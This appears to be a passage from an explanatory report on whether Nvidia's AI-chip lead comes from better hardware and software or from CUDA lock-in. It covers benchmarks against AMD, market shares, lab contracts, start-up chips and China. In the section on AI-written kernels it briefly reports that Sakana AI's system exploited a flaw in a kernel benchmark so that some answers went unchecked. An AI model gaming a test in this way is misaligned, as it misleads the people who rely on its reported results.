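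Buyers also need to be able to get the chips. AMD's next model, the MI325X, shipped so late that most customers skipped it and bought Nvidia's newer B200, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD vs NVIDIA Inference Benchmark*. So few companies rented out AMD chips in 2025 that rental prices stayed high, and anyone renting for less than six months got better value from Nvidia.

Finally, the chip needs software that can make use of its speed.

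### The cost of a unit of work

A buyer can combine price and speed in one figure:

*cost per unit of work = (chip cost + energy cost) / (peak speed × utilisation)*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that real work achieves. In an invented example that leaves energy aside, a rival chip has 1.3 times the leader's peak speed and costs 10 percent less, but its software is worse:

| | Leader | Rival |
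|---|---|---|
| Price | 100 | 90 |
| Peak speed | 100 | 130 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 25% |
| Speed achieved | 40 | 32.5 |
| Cost per unit of work | 2.50 | 2.77 |

Work done on the rival chip costs about 11 percent more than the same work on the leading chip. If better software raised the rival's utilisation to 28 percent, the costs would be about equal. At 40 percent, the rival would be 31 percent cheaper.

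SemiAnalysis' *MI355X vs B300* estimates that a very large owner pays $1.50 an hour for AMD's MI355X and $2.26 for Nvidia's B300, including power and the data centre. With 8-bit numbers, the AMD chip has 12 percent more peak speed, so it is cheaper per unit of work if its utilisation is at least 59 percent of the B300's. With 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, it has 25 percent less peak speed, so it needs at least 89 percent of the B300's utilisation to be cheaper.

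### How CUDA works

Nvidia's CUDA platform helps programmers achieve high utilisation. Its foundation is an extended form of C++, in which a programmer writes a small function called a kernel. The chip runs thousands of copies of the kernel at once on different data. If the task is to add two lists of a million numbers, for example, each copy can add one pair.

Writing a fast kernel is difficult, so Nvidia supplies libraries of prewritten ones. The fastest way to multiply two matrices depends on their shape, and Nvidia's library usually picks a good method automatically. In 2024 AMD's library picked the wrong one for most shapes. Users could search for better methods themselves, but the search took an hour or two, and they had to repeat it after even a small change to their program.

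Most AI researchers use these libraries through a framework such as PyTorch. A researcher writes a multiplication as one line of PyTorch, and PyTorch calls the chipmaker's library to run it. For some time in 2024, PyTorch had two commands for the same multiplication. Each used a different AMD library, and the command most people used was much slower.

Many programmers also know CUDA well. They can write a kernel when no library has the one they need, and can find out why a program is slow.

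AMD's equivalent platform, ROCm, has a similar language called HIP and a tool that translates CUDA code into HIP. AMD made many of its libraries by adapting Nvidia's. Patel and colleagues argued that AMD couldn't expect to match Nvidia's software by building on it.

### Which parts make it hard to leave?

Switching from Nvidia's CUDA is hard because of the kernels a customer has written and the skills its programmers have learned. A customer who moves to AMD has to translate those kernels, tune them for a different chip and test them again. Code written only in PyTorch is much easier to move, since the same line can call either Nvidia's or AMD's library.

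Even a start-up with no existing code or staff would prefer the chip with the better libraries, so Nvidia's tuned libraries make its chips more useful rather than harder to switch away from.

CUDA also has an indirect network effect, because users find bugs. Meta leads the development of PyTorch but did not train its language models on AMD's MI300X, and Patel and colleagues found that the parts of PyTorch Meta didn't use on AMD chips tended to have many bugs. Nvidia also provided more than 1,000 chips for testing and developing PyTorch, while AMD's team for communication between chips had regular access to fewer than 32.

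### What SemiAnalysis found in 2024

Patel and colleagues timed matrix multiplications of the sizes Meta had used to train a 70-billion-parameter model. With 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's H100 achieved about 720 trillion operations per second, or 73 percent of its specified peak. AMD's MI300X achieved about 620 trillion, or 47 percent. The MI300X was 14 percent slower in these tests, even though its specified peak is 32 percent higher.

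Even that result needed special software that an AMD engineer had put together for the test, and it took five hours to build. The chip ran even slower with the public version. For a couple of months that summer, a standard PyTorch routine had run on the MI300X at less than 2 percent of the chip's peak speed, and nobody at AMD noticed until someone reported it.

The researchers also trained four models on a single server. The H100 beat the MI300X on all four, both with AMD's public software and with the special version. AMD then sent an experimental version, which let the MI300X win on two of the four. This suggests that unfinished software had been limiting the chip's performance. But the weak links were part of the hardware. With two servers, the H100 was 10 to 25 percent faster, and the researchers say the gap widens when more servers share the work.

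The MI300X cost less to own than the H100, but not by enough to offset its slower training. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) report in *AMD 2.0* that AMD put much more effort into its software after the test.

### Inference in 2026: wins on both sides

By August 2026 the result depended on the model and the software. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), SemiAnalysis replayed 393 recorded sessions of its staff using the coding agent Claude Code. The chips had to serve open-weight models to many such users at once. These sessions are long, so a chip has to handle far more text than in an ordinary chat.

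Serving more users at once lowers the cost per token but makes each user wait longer, so one chip can be cheaper when users can wait and another when they need fast responses. The comparison also depends on the serving software. The main open-source programs are vLLM and SGLang, and AMD has its own, ATOM.

| Model | AMD's MI355X against Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | As cheap as the B200 with some software until 21 August, when an update put the B200 ahead |
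| Kimi K3 | With ATOM, better value than Nvidia's GB300 for tasks that take 40 to 60 seconds |
| GLM 5.3 | With ATOM, better value than the GB300 at some speeds; with SGLang, up to five times as expensive |
| MiniMax M3 | Far behind |
| Qwen3.5 | With SGLang, more than 20 times slower at 90 tokens per second per user |

The two results for GLM 5.3 come from the same AMD chip, but a buyer can't always choose the faster software. Quilici and colleagues report that most AI labs don't want to use ATOM in their products because it lacks many features they need.

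At the speed where Nvidia was five times cheaper, AMD's chips would have been poor value even if they had been free, because running them still costs money. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* calls that result a snapshot because AMD's software was improving quickly.

AMD had trouble with MiniMax M3 partly because its software couldn't group memory copies into batches. When a long session fills the accelerator's memory, the server can move some of the data to ordinary memory and copy it back later. Until a recent update, AMD's software made these copies one at a time. SemiAnalysis' *MiniMax M3 on AgentX* notes that no specification sheet would list such a gap, and a test with short requests would never reveal it.

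Memory size helped AMD with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and doesn't fit on a server with eight B200s. AMD's MI355X has about one and a half times as much memory as the B200. Nvidia's customers had to split the model between servers, and until recently vLLM couldn't combine splitting with an important method for producing tokens faster. Nvidia's older chips also performed badly on Kimi K3, which SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes more to a lack of tuned kernels than to the chips themselves.

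Software can change a chip's value quickly. Between February and May 2026, new kernels and settings raised the top speed of AMD's MI355X on short Qwen3.5 requests from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis. In the August test, which used long requests, AMD was still far behind on the same model, so the improvement didn't extend to every kind of work.

### What the industry's own tests show

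Chipmakers also submit results to MLPerf, a set of benchmarks run by the industry group MLCommons. Companies choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use, so their results need to be compared carefully. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that AMD came first on the model DeepSeek R1 in the September 2026 inference round, but it used 512 chips and Nvidia used 288. AMD would have needed a total 78 percent higher than Nvidia's to match it per chip. Nvidia led on another model, GPT-OSS 120B, in groups of both 8 and 72 chips.

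AMD's newest accelerator, the MI455X, again has more memory than its Nvidia rival, with 432 GB to the new Rubin's 288 GB, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator*. This time AMD says its chip is also faster in use, processing DeepSeek R1 up to 30 percent faster per chip than Nvidia's published result for Rubin, according to Hart (2026), in *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*. The figure comes from MLPerf's offline test, which supplies all the requests at once and doesn't limit how long each one takes, so it is a better guide to overnight work than to a chatbot.

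Supply may matter more to buyers than the 30 percent. SemiAnalysis predicted that manufacturing delays would push mass production of complete MI455X systems into 2027. AMD denied this, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays*.

Nvidia's lead is clearer in training, where MLPerf measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set level of accuracy. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak and colleagues, 2026) reports that AMD entered three benchmarks in June 2026. Nvidia listed wins on seven and used up to 8,192 chips together. *MLPerf Training v6.0* (Schilling) puts AMD's maximum at eight chips, although AMD (2026) said it had moved beyond single servers.

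In November, Nvidia came first on every training benchmark and was the only company with results on all of them, according to its own account, *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026). Google may now be its closest competitor at large scale. According to the headline of Schilling's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, Google kept pace as Nvidia scaled up to 10,240 chips.

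### Start-ups with faster chips

Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras each designed a chip that beat Nvidia's on some measure. All three put a large amount of memory on the chip itself, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. A chip can read this memory many times faster than the separate memory a GPU uses, but each byte takes up much more silicon.

A Groq chip has only 230 MB of memory, so a 70 GB model needs more than 300 of them, though it would fit on a single H100. The Groq system can give each user much faster answers, but it has to serve a lot of users to pay for the chips.

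The British company Graphcore put 900 megabytes of memory on its second-generation chip. That was a lot for the AI models of 2020, but language models soon needed more. Graphcore also had to persuade programmers to learn its own software, and it sold few chips. The Japanese investment company SoftBank bought it in 2024, reportedly for less than investors had put in.

Groq and Cerebras got around the software problem by running popular models on their own chips and selling access over the internet, so customers never have to program the chips themselves. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer, agreed in January 2026 to supply OpenAI with computing worth more than $10 billion.

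Groq and Cerebras both found buyers who paid extra for quick answers. Nvidia's chips have not clearly caught up in response speed. In August 2026, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* included a test of whether new software could make Nvidia's chips competitive with Groq and Cerebras at serving one request at a time.

### The hardware lottery

These comparisons take today's AI models as given, but researchers developed those models on the chips they had. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

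Hooker's main example is the neural network, the technique behind today's language models. Researchers had most of the necessary methods by the end of the 1980s, but few people considered large neural networks promising until about 2012. Ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices. Researchers then found that graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies had developed for video games and films, were very good at this kind of multiplication. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

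Neural networks were held back for decades until suitable hardware became available, and Hooker warned that other ideas may be held back in the same way now. One possible example is the capsule network, a design meant to recognise objects from different angles. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips, because much of its computation was not matrix multiplication. We don't know whether capsule networks would have become useful on a chip that suited them.

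Chipmakers have little reason to build such a chip. Hooker estimated that developing a new one costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so companies design for models that already have paying users. Researchers then prefer ideas that run well on those chips. This resembles the feedback between users and programmers, with research ideas taking the place of programs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that this feedback may now favour transformers, the design behind most language models, over text diffusion, a different way of generating text.

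The leading chip can influence what counts as good performance. In August 2024 PyTorch added a tool that lets researchers try new forms of attention, the part of a transformer that relates words to one another, without spending weeks writing a kernel. It worked on Nvidia's chips immediately but had serious bugs on AMD's until December. Researchers testing new forms of attention that autumn had a good reason to use Nvidia's chips, and the resulting models would have been tuned for those chips first. Qwen3.5, the model on which AMD did worst in 2026, uses a form of attention developed by researchers at MIT and Nvidia.

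Researchers can influence the hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for chips that are not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to make those chips.

### Was Nvidia's hardware simply better?

Nvidia's success may not need a lottery to explain it, because for most of this period its chips were also the best overall. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that Nvidia counts 291 MLPerf wins for itself since 2018, nine times as many as all other companies combined. When AMD's MI325X entered the training tests, it matched the H200, an improved H100 that Nvidia had already replaced. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia's Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* concluded that AMD was one generation behind.

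The count of MLPerf wins exaggerates Nvidia's lead because AMD had not submitted any training results by the end of 2024. MLPerf also tests the chip and its software together, so a win doesn't show which of them gave the advantage. The 2024 comparison separates them more clearly. AMD's MI300X had more memory and, with experimental software, won some training tests on a single server. But Nvidia's H100 had much better links between chips, which companies need to train large models on thousands of chips.

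The objection is therefore largely right about the choice between Nvidia and AMD, at least for training. It doesn't answer Hooker's broader point, because both companies' chips specialise in matrix multiplication. Competition between them can't show whether a very different chip, running a very different kind of model, would have been better than both.

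## Are rival AI chips overcoming Nvidia's software advantage?

Nvidia's sales are still growing fast, although several of its largest customers now also use other chips. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, or about 93 percent.

Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, just over half. The other $47.5 billion came from smaller cloud companies and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to this second group rose 195 percent in a year, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 70 percent. Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, points out that hyperscalers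 are building their own chips to replace Nvidia's. They are still buying many more Nvidia chips each year, but their purchases are growing more slowly than other customers'.

### How large is Nvidia's share?

| Measure | Nvidia's share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from AI chips | 83% | 2023–2025 |
| AI computing power | About 60% | November 2026 |
| Computing that leading AI labs have agreed to buy | 39% | November 2026 |
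| Mentions of AI chips in research papers | About 91% | 2026 (projected) |

The second figure, from Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), best indicates Nvidia's current position. The first and third come from a JPMorgan report described in Eastmoney's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026), and the last comes from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026).

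Higher estimates are common. Huxiu's *英伟达，"护城河"遭围攻* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the accelerator market at about 90 percent, and GO Markets cites analysts who put AMD's at about 10 percent. Together, these estimates leave no room for the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, so they probably count only chips sold to other companies.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures computing power by comparing each chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. This method doesn't account for differences in software, which affect how much of a chip's peak speed its users achieve. If Nvidia's chips make up 60 percent of the world's peak computing power, and their users achieve 40 percent of peak speed while users of other chips achieve 30 percent, Nvidia's chips do 67 percent of the actual computing.

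Nvidia has a larger share of revenue (83 percent) than of computing power (60 percent) because its chips are expensive. If both figures covered the same chips, buyers would be paying about three times as much per unit of peak speed for Nvidia's chips as for its rivals'. The real difference is probably smaller, because the figures cover different periods and the price of a Google chip may leave out Google's design costs.

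### What Google, Amazon and AMD have sold

Google designs the overall architecture of its accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and the manufacturing orders. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equal to around 5 million H100s, with TPUs making up the largest part. An expert interviewed by the research firm Third Bridge in late 2025 said Google kept 75 to 80 percent of its TPU capacity for itself.

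Anthropic is the most important outside customer for Google's TPUs. In October 2025 it agreed to use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, according to the newsletter UncoverAlpha. AI companies often measure contracts by the electricity the chips will need, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In April 2026 Anthropic added about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity, which Broadcom will supply from 2027.

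Amazon's AI accelerator is called Trainium. Anthropic described Project Rainier, the cluster it uses at Amazon, as having hundreds of thousands of chips across several US data centres. According to InterCapital, an April 2026 agreement gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon's chip business brings in more than $20 billion a year, but that figure includes its ordinary server processors.

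AMD depends on two large agreements. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD accelerators, and Meta made a $60 billion deal in early 2026. The Meta deal shows that Meta expects AMD's chips to be good value for some of its work. Altium's *NVIDIA AI Chip Market Share at 80%* goes further and says the deal proves that leading labs can move away from CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. But Meta was already one of AMD's main customers in 2024, when it did not train its language models on AMD's chips. AMD's whole data-centre business, which includes ordinary processors, had revenue of $6.7 billion in the quarter before Huxiu's August report. Nvidia's latest quarterly figure is 16 times as large.

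Nvidia's 39 percent share of the leading labs' contracts suggests a much larger change to come. Broadcom's custom chips have 24 percent, TPUs 16, AMD 15 and Trainium 6. However, OpenAI may account for most of the contracted capacity. It has contracts for 26 gigawatts, of which 10 are for Nvidia systems, 10 for Broadcom chips and 6 for AMD chips. If those 6 gigawatts make up all of AMD's 15 percent, the labs' total is about 40 gigawatts and OpenAI has nearly two thirds of it.

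Most of this capacity is not running yet. Air Street Press reported in July that OpenAI's Broadcom chip had not shipped in large numbers. It also reported that, of about 2 million chips it tracked in Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell systems, customers were using less than 5 percent, and 80 percent had only been announced.

Anthropic's contracts show what a company buys when it can already use several kinds of chip:

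| Supplier | Main chips | Commitment | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 to 2029 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the first two amounts, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the third. Spread evenly, the Google and Amazon minimums come to $27.5 billion a year, while the SpaceX deals could cost about $33 billion a year. Anthropic may therefore spend as much on Nvidia's chips as on TPUs and Trainium together in the next few years. The balance may change after that, because Anthropic has signed up for another $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity starting between 2028 and 2031.

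### Why the largest buyers can leave first

Anthropic built software that assigns its work to Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips. According to its prospectus, this took "years of significant investment". Few companies could justify that, but Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If running each job on the most suitable chip cut that spending by 3 percent, Anthropic would save about $296 million a quarter, enough to employ more than 1,000 engineers at $1 million a year each.

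For a company that spends $1 million a year on computing, the same 3 percent saving is worth $30,000 a year. If two engineers who each cost $300,000 a year need six months to move its code, the move costs $300,000, which would take ten years to recover. The chips would probably be obsolete by then. To recover the cost in one year, the company would need to save 30 percent.

Large companies can also avoid Nvidia's profit margin by designing their own chips. Huxiu puts the price of a top Nvidia accelerator at about $30,000, so at a gross margin of 75 percent it costs about $7,500 to make. Suppose a hyperscaler designs a chip that costs the same to make, and its manufacturing partner takes a margin of 50 percent. The hyperscaler pays $15,000 per chip, half of Nvidia's price, so its chip needs to do only half as much work to match Nvidia's on chip cost per unit of work. It has to do somewhat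 better than that to cover design and electricity. A $1 billion design adds $1,000 per chip if the company makes a million chips, but $100,000 per chip if it makes only 10,000.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A rival could therefore overtake Nvidia by winning most of these five companies' orders, even if every small company stayed with CUDA.

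Research papers give some idea of which chips smaller organizations use. Air Street Press projects that papers published in 2026 will mention Nvidia's chips 44,715 times and AMD's 472 times. AMD's count has nearly doubled in a year, but mentions of TPUs have fallen by 7 percent, even though Google and Anthropic are using more of them. Many papers don't name a chip, and the counts mostly reflect universities and smaller companies because the largest labs publish little of their best work. Third Bridge's expert said one reason TPUs have not spread among these smaller users is that knowledge of how to program them stays largely inside Google.

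### Can AI models write the missing chip code?

If AI could do 90 percent of the small company's engineering work, moving its code would cost $30,000, and a 3 percent saving would repay that in one year instead of ten. Researchers have tested part of this idea by asking AI models to write kernels, the small functions that run on an accelerator.

Early attempts to use AI models to write kernels had poor results. In February 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere published KernelBench, a test in which a model must replace 250 pieces of PyTorch code with faster kernels. The best models produced a correct kernel that matched PyTorch's speed in less than 20 percent of cases. The same month, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that it said could make common operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers found errors, and Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited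 a flaw in the test that let some of its answers go unchecked.

Progress since then has been fast. In December 2025 Meta reported that its KernelEvolve system produced correct kernels for all 250 KernelBench problems and wrote 160 standard PyTorch operations for three kinds of hardware. Meta said the system cut weeks of work to hours. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 matched its best human applicants on a two-hour test of making code faster on a simulated chip. The chip doesn't exist outside the test, so the model had little existing code to copy.

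These results make it likely that AI has greatly reduced the work of translating kernels. A company switching chips also has to check that the new code works with everything else it runs. A kernel may pass a test on a few inputs but introduce small numerical errors that spoil a training run weeks later. Some faults appear only when hundreds of chips work together. PyTorch's ordinary code is also easier to beat than Nvidia's best hand-tuned libraries, so a kernel that outperforms it may still be slower than those libraries.

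AI can make switching from Nvidia to AMD easier without making AMD's chips better value relative to Nvidia's, because Nvidia and its customers can use the same AI models to improve CUDA code. AMD had capable coding models and a strong incentive to improve its software, yet it was still far behind Nvidia on some new AI models in SemiAnalysis's August tests. AMD's rapid progress earlier in the year shows that such gaps can close quickly once engineers work on them, with or without AI.

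The most useful test would follow companies as they move a complete product from one chip to another, with and without AI help, and measure the engineers' hours, the faults and the final cost per token. A small company can't tell from results on separate kernels whether its move would cost $30,000 or $300,000.

### When supply and financing decide the sale

A customer may prefer one accelerator and buy another because the first is unavailable. Every accelerator maker needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, packaging that joins the memory to the processor, and factories that can produce the most advanced chips. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon compete for all three, and Epoch AI tracks how much of the world's capacity each company uses.

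Suppose a rival's chip is 20 percent better value than Nvidia's, but its maker has reserved packaging for only 100,000 chips. It will sell only 100,000 even if customers want a million, and many of the customers it can't supply will buy from Nvidia. Nvidia has reserved supplies on a very large scale, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to its November results.

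Shortages can help Nvidia's rivals too. Huxiu reports that hyperscalers are expanding their data centres faster than chip supply is growing, so they will almost inevitably look for alternatives. Some recent orders for TPUs and AMD's chips may therefore come from companies that would have chosen Nvidia if it could have delivered.

Chipmakers also help their customers pay. By July 2026, Nvidia had made up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centres, according to figures from The Information in a newsletter by Parekh (2026). In some cases it promised to pay a landlord if the tenant defaulted, which helps small cloud companies borrow money and fill the buildings with Nvidia's chips. AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each as it meets its purchase targets. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic.

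These arrangements resemble the subsidies that Liebowitz and Margolis expected to favour the better technology. But Nvidia's market lead alone allows it to offer more support, so the amount is not good evidence that its chips are better.

### China

Governments have more influence than buyers over which AI chips sell in China. The United States began restricting exports of advanced accelerators in 2022, and Nvidia responded by designing weaker versions for Chinese customers. These versions made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's sales while they were legal, according to Epoch AI. The US banned two of them, the A800 and H800, in October 2023. Nvidia replaced them with the much weaker H20, which the US stopped it from selling in April 2025. So even when Chinese companies could buy from Nvidia, they were usually choosing between a Chinese chip and a deliberately weakened Nvidia one.

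China has also restricted purchases. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. Epoch AI expected Nvidia to sell its H200 in China in 2026, but Nvidia assumed no revenue from accelerators for Chinese data centres in its forecast for the quarter after October.

Analysts expect Chinese chips to supply 90 percent of China's domestic market, with Huawei and Cambricon gaining the most, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. This share tells us very little about quality, because rules limit Chinese buyers' choice and Huawei would gain customers whether its chips were better or worse than Nvidia's. Sales in countries where buyers can choose either would be more informative, but Epoch AI (2026) had no evidence of significant Huawei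 sales outside China and counted all Huawei chips as Chinese-owned.

The restrictions could still make Huawei's chips better. Chinese programmers who have to use them will find bugs and write the missing libraries, much as engineers improved the light-water reactor after the US Navy chose it. Mentions of Huawei's Ascend 910 in research papers are rising, from 137 in 2025 to a projected 213 in 2026, though that is less than half of AMD's count. If Huawei wins customers in neutral markets, it may do so on merit, even though its first customers had little choice.

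### A better product or lock-in?

Nvidia may lead because its chips and software together do more useful work for the money, or because its customers would lose too much by switching to a rival. Both can be true, and the reasons may vary by customer.

Anthropic's purchases support the first explanation. It has paid for software that runs on all the main chips, so old CUDA code should not force it to use Nvidia. Yet it signed up for as much as $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing in 2026. It either found those chips good value or couldn't get enough of the others soon enough. In *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, Chen (2026) reported in June that Nvidia's dominance was extending further into inference. Most observers expected its rivals to do best there because customers need less of CUDA's flexibility.

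Nvidia has 39 percent of the leading labs' contracts but 91 percent of the chip mentions in research papers, as we would expect if switching costs mostly hold back small users. But small users may also have better reasons to choose Nvidia than large labs do. They often try many different kinds of model, which requires more software libraries, and they can't negotiate the prices that Anthropic gets from Google.

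To separate switching costs from other reasons for choosing Nvidia, researchers could compare new companies that have never written CUDA code with similar companies that have a lot of it. If both groups choose Nvidia equally often at the same prices, switching costs are probably not the main reason. If the new companies choose TPUs or AMD's chips much more often, switching costs are keeping the others with Nvidia. This comparison would only work when every chip is easy to buy, because during a shortage new companies may take whatever they can get.

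AI-written code may soon provide another test, because it could lower the cost of moving to other chips. If small companies then leave Nvidia even though the chips and their prices have not changed, switching costs were keeping them there. If they stay, they probably prefer what Nvidia sells. For the largest buyers, what they do when they are free to leave will be better evidence. For example, Microsoft can't hold Anthropic to any part of their contract that Microsoft fails to deliver, so late deliveries will let Anthropic choose its chips again.
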